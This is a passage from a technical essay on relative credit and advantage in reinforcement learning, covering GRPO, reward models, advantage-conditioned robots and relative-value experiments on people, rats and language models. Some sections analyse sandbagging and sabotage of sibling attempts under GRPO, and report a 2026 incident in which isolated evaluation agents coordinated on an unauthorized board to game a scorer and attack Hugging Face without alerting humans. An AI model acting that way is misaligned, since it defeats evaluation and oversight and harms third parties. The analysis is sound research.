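Ordinary training doesn't reinforce this kind of sacrifice. In Ranked Reward, a game's result trains the network only on the positions and moves of that game. Deliberately scoring 0.8 therefore counts against the moves that produced that score, while later moves get the credit for the easier wins it makes possible. The same happens when credit is the score minus an average baseline. If an agent deliberately scores 0 on one attempt in ten and scores 10 on the rest, its average is 9. Each deliberate failure gets a credit of −9 and each other attempt gets +1, so training removes the deliberate failures.

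Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when this protection fails. They had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point on the next step, so always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5. The agent learned by REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, so each update counted only the immediate reward. The incentive to cooperate was present, but the updates did not reflect it, and the agents almost always learned to defect, as intended.

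Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Cooperating on one step raised an agent's reward on the next, so selection favored agents that cooperated, although no single update gave them credit for the immediate reward they gave up. Shorter intervals between replacements and larger populations strengthened the effect.

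Cooperation appeared even when selection was based on a single time step, so selection over a longer period isn't the only cause. This happened because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too and is still benefiting from it. Krueger and colleagues found the same confusion between past and present cooperation in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. Their Q-learner ignored future rewards and was not part of a population, yet it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

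The paper's remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent gets the benefit of its sacrifice. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level, except in small populations with the shortest interval, where cooperation was as high as 20%. It didn't work well in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender.

Whether agents that hold down their own records persist depends on what the slower process selects for. If a developer ran a population of Ranked Reward agents and copied those with the most wins, the ones that had kept their thresholds low could spread. They would disappear if the developer instead copied the agents with the best packings, so sandbagging would persist only if selection, like training, used the relative score.

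A developer can also create the incentive inside one episode. In Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers, Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which need not match a single transcript. Suppose a model writes a draft and a revision, and the reward for both is how much the revision improves on the draft. If the revision is worth 9, a draft worth 8 earns 1 point and a draft worth 4 earns 5, so training would reinforce writing the worse draft. A model that wanted only reward would write the worse draft as readily as one that wanted to improve on its earlier work, so the behavior would not be evidence of a comparative goal.

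### Sabotaging other attempts

Mallen's zero-sum reward-seeker aims to get more reward than other attempts at the same or similar prompts would get. He suggests that if a model trained with GRPO found a way, during one attempt, to sabotage the others in its group, training would select for the sabotage.

Suppose two attempts each earn a reward of 6 by working honestly. Sabotage lowers the saboteur's reward by 1 and the other attempt's by 4. Each credit below is an attempt's reward minus the group mean.

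| Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Rewards | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Sabotages | Honest | 5 and 2 | +1.5 and −1.5 |
| Sabotages | Sabotages | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Sabotage lowers an attempt's reward by 1 and raises its credit by 1.5, whatever the other attempt does. A reward-seeker that cared about its own attempt would work honestly, and one with a zero-sum goal would sabotage. GRPO pushes toward sabotage at any starting probability above zero, and the average reward falls from 6 toward 1. REINFORCE with a fixed baseline would train the sabotage away, because its credit would reflect only the lost point.

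A larger group weakens the incentive to sabotage if an attempt can harm only a few others. In a group of eight, harming one other attempt by 4 points lowers the saboteur's credit by about 0.4, but harming all seven raises it by 2.6. On pass/fail tasks, an attempt can sabotage others without lowering its own score. If all eight attempts would pass, they all get zero credit. If one of them makes the other seven fail, the group mean drops to 0.125 and the saboteur's credit rises to 0.875.

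Training can reinforce sabotage only if the attempts share something that one of them can damage, such as a file store or a test server. Developers usually try to isolate attempts from one another. Some attempt also has to try the sabotage, since training can't reinforce what the model never does. Finally, the damage has to reach attempts at the same prompt, because damaging the work of an agent with a different task doesn't change the saboteur's group mean.

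The baseline must also respond in the same round of training, as GRPO's group mean does. Mallen thinks a critic might also create some selection for hostility toward attempts at similar prompts, but this effect is much weaker. The critic lowers its predictions only after it has trained on the damaged results. Every later attempt at those prompts then gets more credit, including attempts that sabotage nobody.

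A habit learned this way could be as simple as locking a shared file. A model would be a zero-sum reward-seeker only if it also looked for new ways to hinder other attempts when it expected this to improve its standing.

### The July 2026 evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but some of them found one another. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board within a week. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform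 for sharing AI models and datasets.

Most of the agents on the board had tasks that were probably impossible to solve as intended, and they wanted to find out how to get a passing score anyway. METR classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and one agent could have several. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier runs, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the collective. The counts come from GPT-5.6 Sol agents that read the transcripts, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely. The investigators also warn that GPT-5.6 Sol, itself one of the models involved, tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing.

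A zero-sum reward-seeker would keep a working cheat from other agents with the same task. Agents on the board shared their cheats instead, and some with identical tasks formed teams. METR didn't notice agents free-riding on others' work, and explicit trades were rare. Agents did overwrite each other's files and ignore requests to wait, but the accounts describe poor coordination and give no sign that any agent was trying to lower a competitor's score. The closest case to rivalry was when one agent considered withholding a method until it had used it, so that widespread use by others wouldn't get the method fixed first.

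This is good evidence that these agents had no general goal of outscoring their peers. It is weaker evidence about what GRPO would reinforce, because an evaluation has no group mean to lower and most of the agents had different tasks.

The same habit had begun in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message board to a training run in May and reports that unauthorized communication became more common over a run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. In OpenAI's illustration of a typical message, an agent posts the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. If the training used group-relative credit, this trade would have raised both agents' credit, because agents working on different questions belong to different groups and each could use the other's answer to outscore the other attempts at its own question.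 Sharing an answer within a group would have reduced the giver's credit.

### Whether agents gave up their scores for the group

Some agents ran experiments to teach the others how the scorer worked, even though those experiments could ruin their own task. This is surprising if training selects for a high score on each attempt.

Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already worked out the secret string by a shortcut and believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. Coordinating agents also recruited volunteers with little of their computing budget left. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another canceled its experiment minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task greater than the benefit.

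The belief was false, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found the string. Agents that thought they had already failed could have passed by submitting it, and some may have given up a real score that they thought was worthless.

Having nothing to lose doesn't explain the help, though, since an agent that wants only its own reward still has no reason to do favors. One explanation from the forum LessWrong is that OpenAI trains its models for swarm-like behavior with multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Liquid intelligence* describes this as speculation. If the agents in such training share a reward, an agent can gain by sacrificing its own chance of success. Suppose ten agents each receive the group's total score, with one point per pass. One has a 20% chance of passing, and the other nine have 10% each, for an expected total of 1.1. If the first agent gives up its chance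 to run an experiment that raises the others to 20%, the expected total rises to 1.8, and so does its own expected reward. Under Mallen's definition, all ten agents are then in one episode, and a reward-seeker on that episode would volunteer.

Relative credit can favor or punish the volunteer, depending on what the program compares. If it compares whole teams that each share a score, the team with the volunteer gets more credit than one without. If it compares the ten agents' individual scores, the volunteer's expected credit falls from +0.09 to −0.18.

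This explanation has some support. OpenAI believes that unauthorized collaboration in training started as a generalization from multi-agent training, and a researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. Neither statement establishes that the agents shared a reward, and METR's remit did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

The agents may also have taken requests on the board as instructions, as METR notes, and OpenAI found that they didn't consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. One agent promised to run a risky experiment because it thought it should obey the collective. It later tried to delay the experiment by two hours, but appears to have given in after another agent pressed it to keep its word.

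*When Models Identify as a Swarm* proposes that, in addition to ordinary reward hacking, the agents came to see themselves as parts of a swarm and put its interests first. Others have suggested that the agents cooperated because they were copies of the same model, but *Liquid intelligence* considers the evidence for this explanation weak.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* treats the swarm as an example of how dangerous strong reward-seeking can be. That fits the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen expects that one reward-seeking instance would readily inform on another to gain reward. METR found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. This is weak evidence about their goals, because nothing in the evaluation rewarded informing. The help they gave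 without reward is harder to reconcile with selfish reward-seeking.

The explanations predict different patterns of sacrifice. Agents that had learned to maximize a shared reward should volunteer more readily when more of their peers would benefit, whereas agents that were following instructions should volunteer when asked. METR's cases include both patterns. Some of the earliest volunteers acted without an assignment and called their actions altruistic, while later ones often gave in to a recruiter.

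## Advantage used as the reward or as an instruction

Ranked Reward uses the agent's performance relative to its past record as the reward. Advantage can also appear outside the update. A reward model trained on human preferences may end up scoring advantage instead of reward. Developers can label the actions in their training data with advantages, then ask the agent for high-advantage actions when they use it.

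### What people's choices teach a reward model

When developers can't write a reward function, they often show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model that scores every step, so that the preferred clip usually has the higher total. If the totals are S₁ and S₂, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

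1 / (1 + exp(S₂ − S₁))

Most researchers treat the fitted scores as estimates of the reward for each step. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) argue that the scores are closer to the optimal advantage. In one illustration, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid and loses 1 point with every step. One clip shows two steps toward the goal, and another two steps away from it. Both clips earn −2, so anyone who judged them by reward would have no preference, but Knox and colleagues expect people to choose the clip in which the agent gets closer.

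Their explanation is that people judge by regret, the amount by which the agent's steps fall short of the best possible play. A step away from the goal loses 1 point and makes the remaining trip one step longer, so its regret is 2. A step toward the goal has no regret. A reward model that fits these judgments scores the step away −2 and the step toward 0, although the actual reward for both is −1. The model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the better clip.

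The fitted scores are values of the optimal advantage:

A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

Q* and V* are the expected returns if the agent acts optimally from then on. Ordinary relative credit compares an action with the agent's usual result, whereas the optimal advantage compares it with the best possible result. The best action in any state therefore scores zero, and every other action scores less.

In an earlier study, Knox and colleagues found that regret fitted people's choices better than reward did. Regret and reward predict the same choices between clips that begin in the same state and run to the end of the task, if the agent's moves have no random effects. Their predictions can differ when people judge fragments of the task.

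### Why the exact advantage is safe as a reward

Suppose a developer mistakes these scores for rewards and trains an agent to maximize their total. In an example with three states, the agent starts at a fork. Going left earns nothing and leads to a room where careful work earns 10 and hasty work earns 4. Going right earns 2 and leads to a room where careful work earns 5 and hasty work earns 1. The task ends after the agent works in either room.

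With perfect play, the agent can expect 10 from the fork, 10 from the left room and 5 from the right room. Going right therefore has an optimal advantage of 2 + 5 − 10 = −3. The last column of the table shows a different reward, which subtracts V* for the current state but leaves out the value of the next state.

| Route | Total reward | Total optimal advantage | Total of r − V*(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
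| Left, careful | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Left, hasty | 4 | −6 | −16 |
| Right, careful | 7 | −3 | −8 |
| Right, hasty | 3 | −7 | −12 |

The optimal advantage takes 10 off every route, so the best total is now zero and the ranking of the routes is unchanged. This follows from a general result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They call any function Φ that assigns a number to each state a potential. A developer can add

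γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, without changing which policies are optimal. Without discounting, the added terms cancel along any route, as in Kakade and Langford's identity, and leave only −Φ(start) if the potential is zero at the end. The agent can't affect that number. If the potential is V*, the new reward is

r + V*(s′) − V*(s)

whose expected value is the optimal advantage. Using the optimal advantage as the reward therefore only subtracts V*(start) from the expected total of every policy.

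The last column doesn't have this property. An agent that maximized it would go right and earn 7 instead of 10, because the standard is lower in the right room, where less is possible. The optimal advantage removes this incentive because it penalizes the agent for the lost value as soon as it goes right. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that the potential form is necessary, in the sense that any other added term can make the best policy score worse than another policy unless one assumes more about the task.

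An agent that pursued the total optimal advantage would thus have a goal of the form R − B, with B fixed before it acted. Within the task, it would make the same choices as an agent with an absolute goal for reward. The two would differ on choices the reward doesn't score, such as which task to start. An agent that wanted return would pick a task worth 100 over one worth 10, while one that wanted optimal advantage would be indifferent, since it can get an advantage of zero from either.

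Behavior during training may not reveal the difference either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that gets potential-based extra reward with one that gets only the original reward but starts with the potential added to its initial Q estimates. It proves that the two make the same updates throughout learning and that, for a broad class of policies, their behavior is indistinguishable.

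### What an approximate advantage does

Real reward models only approximate the optimal advantage, and people's choices don't fully determine it. If the reward model adds 1.5 to every step score on the grid, a step toward the goal scores +1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. The two clips then total 3 and −1. These totals still differ by 4, so the new scores explain people's choices exactly as well as the old ones.

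An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state still walks to the goal, but one that maximizes its total score walks back and forth forever, because each round trip earns 1 point. If the model's error is negative instead, the agent tends to end the task as soon as it can, even if it should continue.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid tasks with simulated preferences, varying the number of comparisons, the length of the clips and the noise in the choices. Each run compared the agent that takes the highest-scoring action with the one that maximizes the total score. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the highest total score available from a loop (a route that returns to its starting state) correctly predicted which agent would do better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

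Their remedy is to include clips that run past the end of the task, where every further step earns zero. This gives the scores a fixed zero to measure from. In 30 larger grid tasks, it greatly improved the agents that maximized the total, although the best score in each state still wasn't exactly zero. With 100,000 comparisons, agents also learned faster from the fitted scores than from the true reward, because the scores already include the long-term effects of each step.

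The experiments used simulated raters that judged by regret, so they show what follows if people judge that way, but not whether they do. If people do, the argument also applies to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximize the score of its current reply and ignore later turns. Knox and colleagues consider this hard to justify if the score is a reward. Ignoring later turns makes sense if the score is an optimal advantage, because that already accounts for the rest of the conversation. Developers would then already be rewarding chatbots for how each reply compares with the best possible reply, not with the chatbot's usual one. The undetermined constant would matter to a reward-seeking chatbot that cared about its total score over a conversation, because it would have a reason to keep the user talking if good replies typically scored above zero.

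### Requesting a result

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, treat every attempt, however poor, as a perfect demonstration of how to get the result it got. They label each action with its result and train a network by ordinary supervised learning to predict the action from the situation and the label. To get good behavior, they give the trained network a label for a good result.

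The experiments used two kinds of label: the return, which is an absolute number, and the advantage. A return label has to suit the situation, since 5 is the best possible result in the right room of the example but a poor one in the left room. An advantage label of +2 means "2 better than usual" everywhere, but the return it stands for depends on the agent that collected the data. If that agent usually gets 5, +2 means a return of 7. Once the agent has improved to 7, +2 means 9, while a return label of 7 still means 7.

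Neither label makes the network a maximizer. With a return label of 7 at the fork, it should go right, although going left can earn 10. The pressure to improve comes from the program that chooses the labels. As the agent collects new attempts, the program chooses labels closer to the better results so far, and in tests it uses a label one standard deviation above the average chosen label.

Advantage labels did substantially better than return labels on all four benchmark tasks. On a simulated lunar landing, the agent with advantage labels scored 238, compared with about 150 for a similar method that used return labels. Training with advantage labels also did about as well as PPO or better, but not as well as the best algorithms of the time. When Kumar and colleagues trained on fixed data from a half-trained agent, return labels did about as well as plain imitation, while advantage labels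 beat the average of the data.

In both versions, the agents' results were close to those the program had requested, including the lower requests. An agent trying to get as much reward as possible, or to beat its usual result by as much as possible, would have ignored a low request.

### Advantage labels on a robot

The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied advantage labels to a much larger model in 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, describe the method, which they call RECAP. The model takes camera images and a written task, and controls a two-armed robot. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps the robot still needs to succeed, with a large penalty for failure. For each short stretch of movement, the program computes

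rewards during the stretch + V(situation after) − V(situation before)

If the result is above a threshold for that task, the program adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the model's input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The model learns to reproduce both good and bad movements, each under its own label. When the robot is in use, the label is always positive, and the robot no longer needs the value function.

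Like the optimal advantage, this formula penalizes moving to a worse situation. In one laundry video, the robot's arm crumples a shirt it has already folded, and the robot then folds it again. The value function gives the crumpling a negative advantage, so the robot doesn't learn from the positive label to make a mess in order to recover well.

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. Compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and the most varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the most varied laundry. On T-shirts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. A version of PPO trained on the same data did far worse, which Amin and colleagues attribute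 partly to the difficulty of computing action probabilities for this kind of model.

The standard for a positive label can rise from one round to the next. Suppose a robot can do a job in three ways, worth 5, 9 and 10, and chooses evenly among them. Its average is 8, so the ways worth 9 and 10 both get the positive label. When given that label, the new policy chooses evenly between those two and averages 9.5. If the program then computes the average from the new attempts alone, only the way worth 10 gets the positive label. RECAP also keeps its older data, so its standard rises more slowly.

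The label doesn't always reflect a comparison, though. RECAP marks every action in the first round of demonstrations as positive, and later does the same for every human correction, whatever the value function predicts. The positive label therefore partly means "what a human operator would do", and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally.

### Goal, command or style switch

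An agent whose goal was to do better than usual would try to do well even under a label for poor work, and it would change its behavior if it learned that its usual result had changed. If the label is a command, the agent should deliver whatever level it specifies, high or low. If the label is a style switch, it selects one kind of behavior from the training data, and the agent doesn't need to know how well it usually does.

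RECAP's label is closest to a style switch. The training program makes the comparison, and the model receives only the outcome, as one of two phrases. Any two phrases would have worked equally well for the training loss. A robot that pursued a favorable comparison might lower the value function's predictions if it could, but learning to imitate actions under a positive label gives it no reason to.

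Kumar and colleagues' numerical labels worked more like commands, but agents don't always respond to such labels. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, trained policies with advantage labels on fixed data for 20 simulated manipulation tasks. The policies often chose equally good actions whatever advantage Zhou and Levine requested. Changing the label from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the actions less than half as much as changing the random noise the policy starts from. Replacing the labels with random ones during training left the updates almost the same. One reason is that the data usually contain only one action for each situation, so the network gets little practice acting differently under different labels.

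A policy that does respond to the label chooses actions whose advantage matches it, even when better actions are available. For the robot that chooses evenly, the three ways of doing the job have advantages of −3, +1 and +2. Given a label of +1, a policy that responds perfectly picks the way worth 9 over the one worth 10. A label of +5 matches nothing in the data, so the policy may act badly.

Zhou and Levine found a way to turn matching into maximizing without changing what the network has learned. If a label y favors actions in proportion to exp(−(y − A)²/2), one can compare what the network does under labels of +1 and −1 and push the choice in the direction of the difference. The difference between the two exponents is

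−(1 − A)²/2 + (−1 − A)²/2 = 2A

The squared terms cancel, so more advantage is always better. Half of this push multiplies each option's original probability by exp(A), which is also the optimal form under a KL penalty. The robot then chooses the option worth 10 about 73% of the time, the one worth 9 about 27% and the one worth 5 less than 1%.

Zhou and Levine also changed the training so that their policies respond to labels. The network learns from several imagined actions in each situation, and the effect of the label is separated from ordinary imitation. On the 20 tasks, whose data came from varied and often aimless behavior, requesting a high advantage from such a policy worked about as well as pushing toward more advantage. On six tasks with near-expert demonstrations, pushing worked much better, probably because the high labels fell outside the data. The same network can thus aim for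 a fixed level of advantage or for as much as possible, depending on how the developer samples from it. Neither aim is a goal of the network itself, since a developer can switch between them without changing the weights.

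## Options learned in one comparison and chosen in another

A policy trained with relative credit might learn how an option compared with its alternatives but not how much reward it gave. This makes no difference to its choices as long as the alternatives stay the same. Psychologists test what people have learned by teaching them to choose within fixed pairs of options and then offering them new pairs. Researchers have since given language models the same test.

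### Two pairs of options

Suppose an agent sometimes chooses between A, with a reward of 1.00, and B, with a reward of 0.75, and at other times between C, with a reward of 0.25, and D, with a reward of 0. It learns by softmax policy gradient and keeps one logit for each option. By the two-action formula, A's logit rises on average by p(1 − p) × 0.25 per attempt, where p is the chance of picking A over B. The gap between C and D is also 0.25, so C's logit follows the same average path. The table shows the logits once the agent picks the better option 90% of the time in both pairs, next to the values that an agent learning absolute rewards would store.

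| Option | Reward | Policy-gradient logit | Stored absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | +1.10 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.75 | −1.10 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.25 | +1.10 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | −1.10 | 0 |

If we now offer the policy-gradient agent a choice between B and C, it picks C 90% of the time, even though C gives a reward of 0.25 and B gives 0.75. It has no preference between A and C, although A's reward is four times as large.

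The baseline doesn't matter here, even in a single run. When the agent samples A and gets a credit of c, A's logit changes by c(1 − p) and B's by −c(1 − p), whether c is the raw reward or the reward minus a baseline. The two logits in a pair therefore add up to zero if they started at zero. If the agent has learned to prefer A to B and C to D, B's logit must be negative and C's must be positive. It will therefore prefer C to B, even if A and B paid 1,001 and 1,000.

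GRPO also removes information about how the rewards in one comparison relate to those in another. After division by the standard deviation, a group split evenly between A and B gets credits of +1 and −1, and so does a group split evenly between C and D.

A learner that stores absolute values avoids the mistake. Like a critic, it adjusts its estimate for each option until the estimate matches the reward, so it picks B over C. Turner and Einhorn's ACTDE also favors B. With its fast estimates, each logit would end up equal to the option's reward, so the agent would pick B over C 62% of the time.

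The example depends on the agent using the same logit for an option wherever it appears. A neural network takes the whole situation as input and could learn a separate preference for B in each context, in which case its choice between B and C would depend on how it generalizes. Adding B against C as a third training pair can also correct the mistake, because B then gains credit for beating C.

### Experiments on people and rats

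Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, ran this kind of test on people. Participants chose between abstract symbols, each with a fixed chance of paying three euro cents, and saw the outcomes of both symbols after every choice. After 30 trials with each pair, the pairs changed without warning. The study looked mainly at the first choice participants made in each new pair, before they could learn from its outcomes.

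In one version, A (which paid 70% of the time) was paired with B (50%), and C (50%) was paired with D (30%). Participants then chose at chance between A and C, and between B and D, although A and B paid more often. In another version, two symbols paid equally often, but participants preferred the one whose partner had been much worse to the one whose partner had been slightly worse. Both results held in a group of 30 people and a group of 24.

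A third experiment, with 21 people, set the two kinds of value against each other. Option A gave a reward 60% of the time and its partner 10%, while option C gave a reward 80% of the time and its partner 70%. When participants chose between A and C, they clearly preferred A, even though it gave rewards less often.

Klein and colleagues argue that policy-gradient learning can't explain these choices, because a policy learner would need a new policy for each new pair and should start without a preference. That is true only if the learner keeps a separate policy for every pair. An agent with one logit per option would be indifferent in the first version and prefer the symbol with the worse partner in the second. With a learning rate of one and the 40 trials per pair used in the third experiment, it would pick A over C roughly 70% of the time, based on its average updates. Klein and colleagues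 also fitted an actor-critic model, which combines a learned policy with a critic, and it predicted the first choices poorly. Their data are therefore compatible with the one-logit learner but don't show that it is the right model.

People don't discard absolute value completely. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 people learned to choose between symbols in four pairs. One pair offered gains of 1 euro, another offered gains of 10 cents, and the other two involved losses of the same sizes. In each pair, the better symbol gave the favorable outcome 75% of the time and the other one 25%. Participants then chose between symbols in all possible pairings, without feedback. They picked the better 10-cent gain symbol in 71% of its appearances and the worse 1-euro gain symbol in 41%, although the first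 was worth 7.5 cents on average and the second 25 cents.

Bavard and colleagues fitted the choices with a score that combines an absolute part, the money, with a relative part, which marks an outcome as favorable or unfavorable for its pair, whatever the amount. The combination fit the choices better than either part alone. The average weight on the relative part was 0.50. It was 0.34 in the group that saw only the outcome of the chosen symbol, and 0.58 in the group that saw both outcomes on half the trials. A higher weight was associated with better choices in the 10-cent pairs and worse choices in the final test.

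Rescaling outcomes to fit each pair helps agents learn when stakes are small. An agent whose credit was proportional to the difference in money would learn the 10-cent pairs ten times more slowly than the 1-euro pairs, but participants chose correctly only 5 to 10 percentage points less often on the 10-cent pairs. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has the same effect as this rescaling.

The largest of these experiments, with 800 people, is in *Two sides of the same coin* (Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri, 2021). Its key choice was between a symbol that paid 10 points a quarter of the time and had been the worse of its pair, and one that paid 1 point three quarters of the time and had been the better of its pair. The first was worth more than three times as much on average, but participants picked it 42% of the time, according to a reanalysis in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive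 valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023). That rate is significantly below chance but far from a complete reversal, which fits a mixture of absolute and relative value.

The effect appears in more than one culture and species. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports strikingly consistent rescaling among participants in eleven countries, while aversion to risk varied between cultures. Ferguson, Soukupova and colleagues (2026) trained humans and rats on pairs A–B and C–D, then offered them a choice between B and C. Bordeaux Neurocampus' summary of the study, *Humans and Rats*, reports that both species consistently preferred C, although B was rewarded more often. The model that fitted best scored each outcome against the average reward in its context, as a V(s) baseline does. Rats can't have misread the instructions or reasoned about what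 the experimenter wanted, so the bias can come from the learning process alone.

### Rewarding oneself for picking the best

Molinaro and Collins propose that people aren't rescaling outcomes at all. On their account, people set themselves the goal of picking the best option available and feel rewarded when they succeed. The value of an outcome is then

ω × (1 if the choice was the best available, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × the reward

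where ω is the weight on the goal. In most of the earlier experiments, this predicts nearly the same choices as rescaling.

To tell the accounts apart, they ran a new experiment with 50 people and two sets of three symbols. Each set had a low, a middle and a high symbol, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. Participants chose among all three symbols in some trials and between two in others. In the two-way trials, one set's middle symbol was always paired with the low symbol and usually won, while the other set's was always paired with the high symbol and usually lost. Rescaling by the range of the whole set gives both middle symbols the same value, whereas a reward for picking the best symbol gives a higher value to the one that usually won.

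Participants chose the usual winner over the usual loser 76% of the time. On average, they rated the usual winner at 56 points and the usual loser at 39, although both had yielded about 50. The result held in a second sample and in a control experiment that kept the unavailable symbol and its outcome on the screen to discourage participants from treating two-way trials as separate contexts.

The experiment is strong evidence against rescaling by the range of the whole set. It is weaker evidence for an internal goal, because an agent with one logit per option would also prefer the usual winner. That symbol would gain credit from its wins, while the other middle symbol would lose credit. Molinaro and Collins didn't include a policy-gradient learner in their model comparison for this experiment. The ratings are harder to explain with logits, since a logit doesn't represent points, but a person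 might judge a symbol's worth partly by how readily they would choose it.

### Experiments on language models

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the test for two language models. It presented eight options in four fixed pairs, then in all 28 possible pairs. One new pair combined an option worth about 18, which had been the better of its original pair, with one worth about 21, which had been the worse of its own.

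Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, extended the test to five tasks and four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. The prompt described slot machines labeled with letters and asked the model to maximize its payoffs. After each choice, the program added the outcomes of all the machines on offer to a history in the prompt. In the final test, the models chose between new pairs of machines, and the program stopped adding outcomes to the history. In half the runs, the history also included explicit comparisons of each round's outcomes.

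The table shows how often the models picked the machine that had done better against its original partners. A perfect maximizer would also pick that machine much of the time, because it often pays more, so a rate significantly above the maximizer's indicates a bias.

| Task | Perfect maximizer | Plain history | History with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight machines, −€1 to €1 | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6% |
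| Four machines, 0 or 1 point | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Eight machines, about $12 to $39 | 62.5% | 72.1% | 92.6% |
| Ten machines, about $8 to $92 | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| Eight machines, $10 to $44 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 72.1% |

With a plain history, the bias was significant in the third and fifth tasks. With comparisons, it was significant in every task except the one with ten machines, where a perfect maximizer picks the relatively better machine nearly every time, so a bias could hardly show. The comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5% and lowered it on the new pairs from 77.1% to 73.4%. A mixture of absolute and relative value best fitted the models' choices, as it does for people. Hayes and colleagues also found preliminary signs of relative coding in the internal activations of a model that had only been pretrained, so the bias may come from human text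 rather than later training. Their study, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, appeared in a journal in 2025.

The absolute level of reward still affects how language models respond to feedback in a prompt. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that negative rewards led models to explore substantially more than equivalent positive ones. The paper attributes this to reward conventions in pretraining data, from which models may have learned what scale to expect. A policy-gradient learner whose baseline moves with the rewards would behave the same in both cases.

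None of these experiments tests relative credit, because the models' weights never changed. The models learned from outcomes written in the prompt, which still contained every reward when they made their final choices. A model that picked the machine worth 18 over the one worth 21 had the information to do better but used it badly. The agent with one logit per option no longer has that information, because its logits don't record that A and B gave higher rewards than C and D.

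A direct test would train a model with GRPO on prompts that offer A against B or C against D, without showing it the rewards, and then offer B against C. The result would depend on whether the model generalizes from options or from whole prompts, and on what the options are. If B were a working program and C a slightly improved but still broken one, a capable model could guess that B would score higher without having learned this from the GRPO updates. A reward-seeker would make this guess and choose B.

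### A misplaced preference or a comparative goal

An agent that picks C over B has a context-bound preference, which fits the comparison in which it was learned but leads the agent to misjudge value elsewhere. This differs from a comparative goal. An agent that knew the payoffs and wanted to beat the average payoff of the pair on offer would choose B, because the average for B and C is 0.50, which B beats by 0.25 and C falls short of by 0.25.

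Choosing C would serve a comparative goal only if each option were still compared with the average of its old pair. C yields 0.125 more than the average of C and D, while B yields 0.125 less than the average of A and B. Telling the agent what B yields can help separate this possibility from a simple misjudgment, because an agent that had misjudged B would then switch to it, while an agent that cared about the old margins would have no reason to.

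The human evidence mostly supports misjudgment as the explanation. When Klein and colleagues kept giving feedback after the pairs changed, participants in the first version of the task gradually learned to choose the better symbol. In the second version, some preference for the symbol with the worse original partner persisted until late in the task. Molinaro and Collins also cite two experiments in which the bias shrank, one where participants occasionally had to estimate the options' payoffs and another where they had already faced choices that mixed options from different contexts.

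Their own account comes closest to a comparative goal, since it makes the reward for an option depend on what else was available. In their example, someone enjoys a chocolate ice cream less after learning that the cart also sells pistachio. By this measure, someone who could have only chocolate would be better off if the pistachio ran out. Someone who can order anything has no reason to want that, because picking the favorite from any menu achieves the goal, and the part of the value that reflects the actual reward favors the menu with pistachio.

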